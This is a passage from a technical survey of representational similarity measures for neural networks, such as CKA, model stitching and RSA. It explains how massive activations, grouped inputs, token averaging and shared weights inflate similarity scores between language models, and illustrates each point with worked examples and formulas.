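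The limit is far too loose to predict the change in loss. For the 2-bit version of Llama on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the limit was 268, while the actual change was 0.37. It ranks versions well, but so do the older measures. Averaged over two models and five benchmarks, the rank correlation with the change in loss was 0.899 for both CKA and SVCCA, and between 0.875 and 0.906 for the variants of PRISM. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.05, and no difference between any two measures was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

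The task makes it easy for the measures to agree. On MMLU, going from 8-bit to 2-bit Llama lowers $\Omega$ from 0.999 to 0.775 and raises the change in loss from 0.0002 to 0.37, with the other versions mostly in order between them. Any measure that falls steadily as damage grows will rank such a series correctly. Two models that different companies trained from scratch don't lie on a scale from intact to damaged, so we can't assume these high correlations hold for them.

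### Model stitching

All these studies use behaviour to check a measure of representations. Model stitching instead uses behaviour as the measure, by testing whether the later layers of one network can work with the output of another's earlier layers.

Take the first $i$ layers of a network $f$ and the layers after layer $j$ of a network $g$. Connect them by a stitching layer $T$, usually a linear map plus a constant:

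$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Training changes only $T$ and leaves the weights of both networks fixed. If the combined network $h$ then performs nearly as well as $g$ alone, the activations of $f$ contain what the rest of $g$ needs, in a form that a linear map can convert.

Because $T$ can undo any invertible linear map, stitching is unaffected by the same changes as CCA. But it doesn't count all directions equally, since directions that $g$ never uses don't affect the result. Its results can therefore differ greatly from CKA's. For example, Yamins and Nayebi's two networks with duplicated features can have a CKA near zero, even though a stitching layer could convert one into the other exactly.

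Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, report several cases on real networks in which two representations are far apart under CKA but compatible under stitching. They favor stitching because its results fit their expectation that networks which perform well learn similar representations. This argument rests on an intuition about what the answer should be, much like the intuition that a measure should separate model families. Their stronger argument is that stitching is directional, so it can show that one network's representation is better than another's for the task, while CKA can only show that the two differ. However, the stitching result depends on the task.

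Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched a network to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA at the join fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for separately trained ResNets after stitching, yet accuracy hardly changed. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the alignment of two kernels limits the error that stitching can add. High alignment therefore implies that stitching will work, but stitching can also work when alignment is low.

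Stitching can also overstate similarity. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on copies in which the colour of a single pixel indicated the class. The second network came to rely on the pixel, and on unmarked photographs it did barely better than guessing. Yet when they stitched its deeper layers into the ordinary classifier, using marked photographs, the combined network agreed closely with the ordinary one. By that depth, the activations of both networks mostly encode the image's class, and a linear map can convert one network's encoding into the other's, however each network identified the class.

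Their remedy is to change the images that train the stitching layer. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network represents the two almost identically. Then they train the stitching layer on these synthetic images to reproduce the second network's responses to them. If both networks ignore the same details, the second network responds to a synthetic image as it does to the original, and the stitching layer learns a useful map. If they rely on different cues, the second network's responses to the synthetic images don't predict its responses to real ones. With this change, agreement dropped to chance for the pixel-reading network but fell much less for networks that differed only in their seed.

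CKA may do better than ordinary stitching on this kind of difference. In ReSi's shortcut test for images, where the shortcut was a coloured dot, CKA perfectly separated the groups of ResNet18 networks. The two experiments differ, though, because ReSi tests only whether a measure puts pairs in the correct order. Athanasiadis and colleagues also point out that there is no independent standard for deciding which form of stitching is right.

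Their evidence comes entirely from image classifiers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applies both stitching and CKA to language models, but stitching is difficult in practice for models from different families. The later layers of a language model need one vector for each of that model's own tokens, and a linear map applied token by token can't supply these if the other model's tokeniser divides the text differently.

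## Why do a few very large activations push language-model scores towards one?

In most large language models, a few tokens have activation vectors hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. These tokens are usually the first in each text, and their vectors point in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. If two models have such vectors at the same tokens, linear CKA between the models is close to 1, even if the rest of their activations have nothing in common.

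These extreme values, called massive activations, occur in only a few features of the affected tokens. The same tokens are usually attention sinks, which receive much of the other tokens' attention although they contribute little to the meaning of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured both in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. The length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first six layers, and the sinks appeared at the same depth.

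### How the first token becomes so large

In models that read from left to right, the first token stands out because each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An attention block gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can read, and an average of many vectors varies less than a single vector. The first token can read only itself, so its vector isn't averaged with others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Llama-2-7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. When they stopped the token at position 10 from reading earlier tokens, it became a new sink. Exaggerating its vector's difference from the average had the same effect, but lengthening the vector did not.

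A feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found a neuron in an early feed-forward block that responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and writes its output into only a few features. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the growth is so abrupt because the feed-forward blocks of these models multiply two weighted sums of the input. When a token aligns with a particular trigger direction, both sums grow together, so the output grows roughly with the square of the alignment.

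Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the whole jump happens in one layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. This may not hold for every model, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage.

After the jump, the residual stream carries the large vector forward, because each later block only adds to it. In Qwen3-4B, the vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, and its direction varies little between texts. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B: once the sink has formed, the first token's normalised vectors at different layers have a cosine close to 1 with each other, while the vectors of other tokens keep changing. The token vectors become more equal in length again only in about the last 15% of layers.

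Before each attention block, a normalisation step brings all tokens' vectors to a similar length. The first token's vector loses its extra length but largely keeps its direction, so the attention block receives almost the same vector at that position for every text. Some attention heads learn to attend to this vector, which makes the token a sink. A sink adds almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that attending to it lets a head stay inactive when its output isn't needed.

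### One direction with most of the variance

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove that one very long vector forces a layer's activations to have a dominant direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the activation matrix then satisfies

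$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \alpha R .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of squares along the first token's direction, and no direction has a larger sum than the leading one. The leading direction's share of the total is therefore at least $(M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. For a text of 100 tokens in which the first vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 20, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 39,600. The leading direction has at least 96% of the total in this case, even if $\alpha$ is zero.

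In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured values nearly coincide with this limit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause by deleting what the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B adds to the first token. After the deletion, the token's vector was at most twice as long as the others, the sinks disappeared, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) counted how many principal directions it takes to reach a given share of the variance. The table shows their results for the middle layer of six models.

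| Model | Width | Directions for 50% of the variance | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 |

Li and Subramani found that the largest single activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The Llama figure seems to contradict Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found very large first-token vectors in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. This is probably because Llama's tokeniser puts a special start token before each text, and the massive activation falls on that token. Li and Subramani recorded activations only at the words they were studying, so they would have missed it. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia do not add a start token by default, so the first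 word of a sentence takes the first position and can receive the massive activation.

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, measured how variance is distributed across the positions in a text. In Mistral-7B, the top 5% of positions accounted for 68.4% of the variance, compared with 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest outlier was 413 in Mistral, 43 in Qwen and 48 in Llama. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can read. That is doubtful, because their texts were 128 tokens long and the window in the original Mistral-7B covers 4,096. The low figure for Llama may again depend on the method, because a start token has the same vector in every text and so adds no variance if one compares texts position by position.

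A model can therefore have massive activations that never enter a similarity score, depending on which tokens the researchers use as rows.

### Ten tokens out of a thousand

Suppose we run ten texts of 100 tokens each through two models and use all 1,000 tokens as rows. In each model, the first token of every text has a vector of length 1,000, and these ten vectors point in the same direction. The other 990 tokens have vectors of length 20, spread evenly over 100 other directions, and their arrangement in one model is unrelated to their arrangement in the other.

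CKA first centres the activations. Their average along the large direction is $10 \cdot 1{,}000/1{,}000 = 10$, so centring moves the first tokens from 1,000 to 990 and the ordinary tokens from 0 to −10. The ordinary tokens' average in the other directions is close to zero, so we can ignore it. The centred Gram matrices then contain three kinds of entry.

| Pair of tokens | Number of entries | Contribution of the large direction, in both models |
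|---|---|---|
| Two first tokens | 100 | 990 · 990 = 980,100 |
| A first token and an ordinary one | 19,800 | 990 · (−10) = −9,900 |
| Two ordinary tokens | 980,100 | (−10) · (−10) = 100 |

The sum of the squares of these contributions is

$$100\cdot 980{,}100^2 + 19{,}800\cdot 9{,}900^2 + 980{,}100\cdot 100^2 \approx 9.8\times 10^{13}.$$

This sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, because the two models have identical entries here.

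The ordinary tokens' own vectors add much less. Each has an inner product of 400 with itself. Two different ones have an inner product that averages zero, with a mean square of $20^4/100 = 1{,}600$. Within one model, the squares sum to

$$990\cdot 400^2 + 990\cdot 989\cdot 1{,}600 \approx 1.72\times 10^{9}.$$

Between the models, the products for different tokens cancel on average because the arrangements are unrelated. Only the 990 products of each token with itself remain, and they sum to $990 \cdot 400^2 \approx 1.58\times 10^8$. With all 1,000 tokens,

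$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{9.8\times 10^{13} + 1.58\times 10^{8}}{9.8\times 10^{13} + 1.72\times 10^{9}} \approx 0.99998 .$$

If we drop the ten first tokens, the first term disappears from both lines:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{1.58\times 10^{8}}{1.72\times 10^{9}} \approx 0.09 .$$

One per cent of the rows raises the score from 0.09 to almost the maximum. The 0.09 comes from the limited number of tokens, so it isn't evidence of similarity either.

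Centring barely helps because it subtracts the same vector from every row, while only ten rows contain the large activation. It reduces the sum of squares along the large direction from 10,000,000 to 9,900,000, a 1% reduction. In general, if a fraction $q$ of the rows have the large activation, centring removes a fraction $q$ of the sum of squares along that direction. It removes everything only when all rows have the same vector.

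*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes a case like this in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that starts every text with the same special token. If each text is represented only by that token, all rows of the matrix are identical before the first layer. Centring turns them into zeros, and the CKA between the first layer's input and output was near zero.

Other measures respond very differently to the same ten tokens.

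| Measure | All 1,000 tokens | Without the ten first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99998 | 0.09 |
| RSA, squared distances and Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| RSA, Spearman correlation | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The measures that give heavy weight to large distances or large directions change the most. CCA, by contrast, gives the large direction the same weight as each of the other 100. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of distances, so a distance of 1,000 counts only as the top of the ranking, and only 2% of the pairs contain one first token and one ordinary token. For neighbour overlap, the first tokens are each other's neighbours, but they don't affect other tokens' neighbour lists.

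Large activations can also distort cosine similarity. They caused the cosines near 1.000 that *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports for Qwen2 and Phi-3. These cosines disappeared when the first token was excluded. With the numbers in our example, if a word has two tokens whose activations have lengths 1,000 and 20, their average has a component of 500 in the common direction and a component of 10 that depends on the word. Two unrelated words then have a cosine of $250{,}000/250{,}100$, or 0.9996.

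### When the large activations fall on different tokens

Massive activations push CKA towards 1 only if they occur at the same tokens in both models. When one direction in each model accounts for nearly all the variance, CKA is approximately the squared correlation between the tokens' positions along those two directions. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) derive this approximation from the variance-weighted formula for CKA in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

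In our example, each model has ten large tokens out of 1,000. CKA is 0.81 if the models share nine of them, 0.24 if they share five, and about 0.0001 if they share none, so it mostly measures how many large tokens the models have in common. Scores between models that process text from left to right are high because the first token of each text is usually a large token in both.

This reason for singling out the first token does not apply to models that read in both directions, such as the encoder of FLAN-T5. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* compared that encoder with Qwen2-0.5B on a few dozen concepts. The table shows the middle-layer scores for the trained models and for copies with random weights.

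| Measure | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Linear CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |

Measured by CKA and Procrustes, training seems to have made the models almost completely unlike each other, but neighbour overlap rose to between three and six times its earlier value. The paper attributes the low scores to a few features with very large values. We would expect this effect if those features are large for different inputs in the two models, but the paper did not test the explanation by removing them. If it is right, leaving out Qwen2's first token was not enough, because the low scores were computed without that token.

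### Outlier dimensions and blocks of similar layers

Researchers noticed the effect of large activations before today's large language models existed. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each feature contributed to the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which each have 768 features per layer. In two late layers of XLNet, a single feature contributed more than 99% of that average. In the final layer, the top feature had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

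These features, called outlier or rogue dimensions, also determined which tokens looked alike. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one feature from XLNet's final layer, the cosine similarities between tokens explained only 2.8% of the variation in the original similarities. The outlier features responded especially to full stops and the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99.

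An outlier dimension can be large at every token, whereas a massive activation is large at only a few tokens. Centring removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but not its variation. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three features still determined the cosines after centring.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect in image networks. In very deep or wide networks, long blocks of consecutive layers looked nearly identical under CKA. They traced the blocks to a small group of images that produced much larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the blocks in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

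The architecture of left-to-right language models favours the first token in every model, so the same inputs dominate in each and scores between models rise. In the image networks, by contrast, the dominant inputs depend on the random seed, so the blocks of two networks look different.

Large language models have similar blocks, though large activations may not be the only cause. Usama and Jung computed CKA for every pair of layers within 13 models, after averaging over the tokens of each text. All 325 pairs in Gemma-2-2B scored at least 0.8, compared with 82% of pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in Mistral-7B. Yet Mistral had the most concentrated variance of the three models in which they measured it. If large activations alone caused the blocks, we would expect Mistral to have more of these high-scoring pairs than Llama. The residual stream probably contributes too, since each layer starts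 from the previous layer's output.

A few directions account for much of the pattern in CKA between neighbouring layers of Llama-2. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared this CKA with how well the layers' leading principal directions matched. In the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and 13B, CKA mostly followed the match between the top three directions, dropping at the layers where these directions changed. The relationship disappeared when the comparison included the top ten.

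### Ways to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected tokens from both activation matrices. This works perfectly in our example, but in practice we have to decide which tokens to drop. The first position is an obvious choice, but full stops and other delimiters can also have very large activations, so it is safer to check the length of every token's vector. There is no natural cut-off, as the difference between 1% and 10% in the image networks shows.

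Another option is to keep every token and rescale its vector to length 1 before centring. In the ten-token example, the large direction then has about the same variance as each of the others, and CKA falls to 0.10. The model does something similar before each attention and feed-forward block, so the rescaled vectors are closer to what the blocks receive. In Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on transformers, linear CKA did better after the normalisation step than in the residual stream, though large activations are only one possible reason. Rescaling may not remove the effect completely. Nguyen and colleagues found that the dominant images still affected CKA with a cosine kernel, although less strongly than with the linear one.

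Standardising works on the features instead. It subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so no feature can dominate through size alone. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it by comparing the cosines between words with human ratings of how similar the words are. They found that it improved the match in nearly all layers and worked better than the alternatives they tried:

- Removing the top principal directions usually helped, but the result depended on how many they removed. In GPT-2's final layer, no number gave a significant improvement.
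- Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped in every layer, but often less than standardising did.
- Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

In our example, standardising lowers CKA to 0.10 if the large direction is a single feature. If the large direction were spread evenly over all features, standardising would have almost no effect. Massive activations usually occur in few features, so the method suits them. However, it makes CKA sensitive to rotation, because rotating the activations first would change which features get rescaled. It also enlarges features that hardly vary and may contain only noise.

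Neighbour overlap and Spearman-based RSA need no such preparation, and *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* chose neighbour overlap as its main measure for this reason. But neighbour overlap ignores the broad arrangement of the inputs, and Wu and Khosla found that language models agree most on that arrangement. Replacing CKA with neighbour overlap therefore changes which kind of similarity is measured, as well as how much outliers affect the score. Researchers can keep their original measure by dropping or rescaling tokens instead.

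### Large activations that do real work

One objection to these remedies is that the model needs its large activations, so a comparison without them leaves out part of how it works. There is good evidence that models use them. When *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* replaced the activations at the first position during text generation, the attention mechanism broke down for the rest of the text. Shi and colleagues argue for weakening sinks instead of eliminating them. When they masked part of the large activation in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without further training, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.9.

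But a feature's size is a poor guide to its importance. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual features to zero in the last four layers of their models and measured how much the predicted words changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the features that dominated cosine similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch between size and importance was smaller in BERT. This fits evidence that sinks matter mainly in the middle layers. Models can also be trained without strong sinks. Li and colleagues suppressed them by changing the attention formula or by normalising each attention head's output, and the second change also made training faster.

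Dropping the rows with large activations from a comparison doesn't change either model, so the objection to removing those activations from a model doesn't apply. The only effect is that the score no longer reflects that both models have large activations at the same tokens. This similarity is real, and researchers can report it separately by listing the tokens, the sizes of their activations and the layers where they appear. The first token's vector is nearly the same for every text, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how a model distinguishes one text from another. For comparing how models distinguish texts, the score without the large activations is more informative.

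For other purposes, the large activations may belong in the score. Someone checking whether compression has damaged a model's attention sinks should keep them. Usama and Jung used the similarity between layers to choose which ones to remove from a model. They tried this on three models, once with cosine similarity after averaging over each text's tokens and once with CKA treating every token as its own row. CKA gave a better compressed model for Mistral-7B, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 29.9 instead of 32.2, but a worse one for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where they found no such concentration of variance. The two methods differ in both the measure and the averaging, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference mattered.

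## How much of a high score comes from the test inputs, the pooling and shared weights?

Many pairs of language models don't have a high CKA, but a pair can score high even if neither model has very large activations. If the test sentences fall into obvious groups, any two models that separate the groups will agree on most of the large distances between sentences. Averaging over tokens removes some of the details that differ between models. Models that started from the same weights may also differ too little for CKA to show it.

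### The range of observed scores

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compares 23 open-weight language models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It represents each text by the vector of its last token, so very large activations at the first token can't raise the score. The score for two models is the average linear CKA over all pairs of layers, one from each model.

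On 1,000 passages from WikiText, this average ranged from 0.106 to 0.92 across 276 pairs, which include each model paired with itself. The highest score was for Phi-4 paired with itself. Self-comparisons score below 1 because the average includes pairs of distant layers. The lowest score was between Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, two sizes of the same model, although models from the same family usually scored higher than models from different families.

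These numbers depend on how we combine the layer scores and on which texts we use. If we match each layer with its most similar counterpart before averaging, the two Gemma models score 0.288 instead of 0.106, and every model scores 1 against itself. The same study computed CKA on two sets of mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. The scores from WikiText agreed relatively poorly with those from GSM8K, one of the mathematics sets.

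Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, averaged all the final-layer token vectors of each text. Many pairs of instruction-tuned models then scored above 0.5. They also compared five embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search.

| Models | Inputs | Vector for each text | Layers | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 language models | WikiText | last token | average over all pairs of layers | 0.106–0.92 |
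| The same 23 | WikiText | last token | each layer with its best match | 0.288–1 |
| Instruction-tuned language models | Alpaca (instructions), TriviaQA (quiz questions) | average over tokens | final layer | many pairs above 0.5 |
| Embedding models | several datasets | the provider's default | output | 0.595–0.881 |

Scores between small models can be much lower. An informal test compared nine layers from each of six models with one to three billion parameters, using an estimator of CKA that corrects for upward bias. For models from different families, the best pair of layers scored only about 0.2, and the average over all 81 pairs of layers was between 0.05 and 0.11. Two Llama models of different sizes averaged 0.61.

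These results come from different tokens, layers and estimators, as well as different models. If one pair of models has a CKA of 0.6 on averaged final-layer vectors and another has a CKA of 0.2 on last tokens over all layers, we can't tell from those scores which pair is more alike.

### Inputs that fall into groups

Suppose two models process 1,000 sentences, 100 from each of ten topics, and each model places the ten topics at equal distances from one another. Ten equally spaced points can form only one shape, so the arrangements of topics match even if the models have nothing in common beyond separating the topics this way. Suppose also that topic accounts for half of the variance in each model. The other half comes from differences between sentences within a topic, is spread evenly over 90 directions, and is unrelated between the models.

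Ten centred points span nine dimensions, so each topic direction has 1/18 of the variance, while each of the other 90 has 1/180. The variance-weighted formula for CKA then gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{9\cdot(1/18)^2}{9\cdot(1/18)^2 + 90\cdot(1/180)^2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91 .$$

The models score 0.91 even though they share only the fact that both separate the topics. If all 1,000 sentences came from one topic, the score would be about 0.08, the chance level for unrelated sets of points of this size.

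*Dogs aren't Cars*, which won both tracks of a representational alignment challenge at the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that when test images span many categories, CKA mainly measures whether both image networks are competent at the task. The networks with the least capacity had the highest CKA. The paper attributes this to small networks having no room for representations of their own and keeping little beyond the categories. Testing with only pictures of dogs exposed disagreements between architectures that the broader set had hidden. The paper claims that this removes the categorical signal entirely, which is an overstatement because dog breeds are categories too.

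One way to correct for the inputs is to measure their similarity before any network processes them. Cui, Kumar and colleagues proposed this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). They start with a table $K_0$ of similarities between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of images. For each network, they find the multiple of this table that best fits the network's own similarity table $K$, and subtract it:

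$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K_0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\langle K, K_0\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}.$$

They then compute CKA or RSA from the two corrected tables. They make the correction because similar inputs produce similar activations in almost any network, so even networks with random weights can score high without it. The same effect may help explain why untrained language models had a high CKA with one another.

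The correction removes only the structure that appears in $K_0$. Two photographs of dogs may have few pixels in common, so correcting with a table based on pixels removes little of the difference between dogs and cars. For text, there is no obvious choice of table. A researcher could use the words that two sentences share or the similarities from an embedding model, and each would remove different structure.

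If the categories are known, it is simpler to subtract each category's own mean from its rows instead of the overall mean. In the ten-topic example, this lowers CKA from 0.91 to about 0.08. But the separation of topics is also a similarity between the models, so it makes sense to report both the original score, which includes that similarity, and the lower one, which measures agreement within topics.

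### Swapping every caption for a similar one

We can also test how much a score depends on individual inputs by changing which rows we pair. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, did this for an image network and a text model, using photographs from COCO and their captions. They used a separate text model to choose, for every photograph, the captions of a different but similar photograph. Two people then judged a sample of 400 substitutions. Weng and colleagues estimate from their answers that both would call 61% of all the new captions wrong.

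Swapping every caption with a similar one gave a CKA of 0.66, while reassigning only a fifth of the captions at random gave 0.46. The random swap lowers CKA more because CKA compares pairs of photographs, and if 80% of the photographs keep their captions, only 64% of the pairs keep both. Swapping similar captions leaves most of the broad arrangement intact.

Weng and colleagues rescaled CKA so that a completely random pairing scored 0% and the original pairing scored 100%. On this scale, the complete swap scored 92%, and a swap using only substitutions that both people had rejected scored 90%. The main comparison used a Gaussian kernel, but the complete swap also scored higher than the random pairing with linear CKA.

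The explanation comes from writing CKA as a sum over pairs of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the two centred Gram matrices, each scaled to a norm of 1, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \langle K_i - K_j,\; L_i - L_j\rangle ,$$

where $K_i$ is row $i$ of $K$. The term $c_{ij}$ is large if the two models agree on how inputs $i$ and $j$ differ in their relation to all the others. Similar inputs differ little, so their terms are small. Pairs in which one caption is among the other's ten nearest neighbours made up 1.7% of all pairs and contributed only 0.26% of CKA. When Weng and colleagues restricted the sum to nearest neighbours, the score kept 40% of its value after the swap instead of 92%.

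Pairing every photograph with its own captions doesn't give the highest CKA. In each of three sets of 500 photographs, between 126 and 135 of the 124,750 possible swaps of captions between two photographs raised CKA. A search for the pairing with the highest CKA would therefore not return the correct one.

Performance fell much more after the swap on tasks that depend on individual captions. Across 22 models trained to match images with text, the share of photographs whose assigned caption ranked first fell to about a tenth of its original value. A high CKA also didn't reliably identify the better models. Among these 22, higher CKA was associated with worse retrieval on COCO but better retrieval on Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs.

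The formula holds for any two Gram matrices, though Weng and colleagues didn't compare two language models. If two language models have a high CKA on varied text, we should expect much of that score to remain when we replace each sentence given to one model with another on the same subject. Researchers could check this by re-pairing the rows of activations they have already recorded.

### Averaging over tokens

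Averaging over tokens strengthens the effect of topics. Suppose 10% of the variance between token vectors comes from the text a token belongs to, and the other 90% varies independently from token to token. Averaging 20 tokens from the same text leaves the variance between texts unchanged and divides the rest by 20. The text then accounts for $0.1/(0.1+0.045)$, or 69%, of the variance. If two models represent the differences between texts similarly but the differences between individual tokens differently, averaging raises their CKA. Real tokens are not independent of their neighbours, so the increase would usually be smaller.

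Averaging also makes cosine similarity depend on length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's vector as a common part $\mu$ plus random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $D$ features. Averaging preserves $\mu$, while the random part shrinks as the text gets longer. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

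$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2 D}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

In their simulation, with 4,096 features, $\sigma = 1$ and a common part $\mu$ of length 10, $\rho$ is 41. The formula then gives the following values for texts that share only $\mu$.

| Lengths of the two texts, in tokens | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 |
| 30 and 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.71 |
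| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.96 |

Mitra and Kumar found the effect in real models. Using 164 programming problems solved in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they measured how close the other languages' activations were to Python's, compared with how close they were to one another. Across four code models, the ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 52% to 75% of the variation in this relative closeness. In CodeLlama-7B, replacing cosine similarity with CKA on matching tokens reduced the explained share from 72% to 13% and reversed the effect.

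The paper suggests that Python looked central to these models because Python code needs fewer tokens. But its formula implies that shorter texts get lower cosines, which would make Python look less central. The experiment shows that length strongly affects cosine similarity, so it doesn't establish whether the models favour Python.

CKA on averaged vectors can also depend on text length. If the average includes a first token with very large activations, that token has a tenth of the weight in a ten-token text and a hundredth in a 100-token text. Two models can then have a high CKA because their averaged vectors both vary with text length.

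Mitra and Kumar also report a mean CKA of 0.9997 for Mistral-7B, both between English and French and between English and German. These scores compare two languages inside one model, so they aren't evidence that different models agree. The method also makes a very high score likely, because the rows are the tokens that a sentence and its translation share, and each of these tokens enters the model as the same vector in both languages.

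Some pairs of sentences have only three of these tokens, which is far too few because any three random vectors with 4,096 independent entries are almost equally far apart. Two unrelated sets of three would therefore have a CKA of about 0.9995. If Mistral's start token counts as one of the common tokens, its very large activations would push the score up further. With the same method, Python and the other programming languages scored 0.65 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.997 in CodeLlama-13B. Such a large difference between two sizes of one model suggests that something other than the programming languages drives the score.

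### Models that share weights

Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one. The new model's activations at a layer are the original activations $X$ plus a change $E$. Let $r = \|E\|_F/\|X\|_F$, so $r = 0.1$ means a change of 10%.

CKA barely responds to small changes of this kind. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, prove this by expanding its numerator and denominator. Both contain a term proportional to $E$, but the two terms are equal and cancel. The largest terms that remain are proportional to the square of the change:

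$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \;\le\; \frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F} + \text{smaller terms} \;=\; 2\sqrt{d}\,r^2 + \text{smaller terms},$$

where $d$ is the effective dimension of $X$.

This is only an upper limit, but in a simple case we can work out CKA exactly. If the change is uncorrelated with the original activations, and is larger in directions where they vary more, in the same proportions, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Procrustes} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

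| Size of the change | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Angle whose cosine is CKA, in radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.28 |
| 33% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.05 |

A 10% change therefore leaves CKA at 0.99. The angle is easier to interpret for small changes, because doubling the change roughly doubles the angle.

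If the change affects only directions with little variance, CKA falls even less. In the ten-direction example, the two representations differ by 41% after the best rotation, although their CKA is 0.999.

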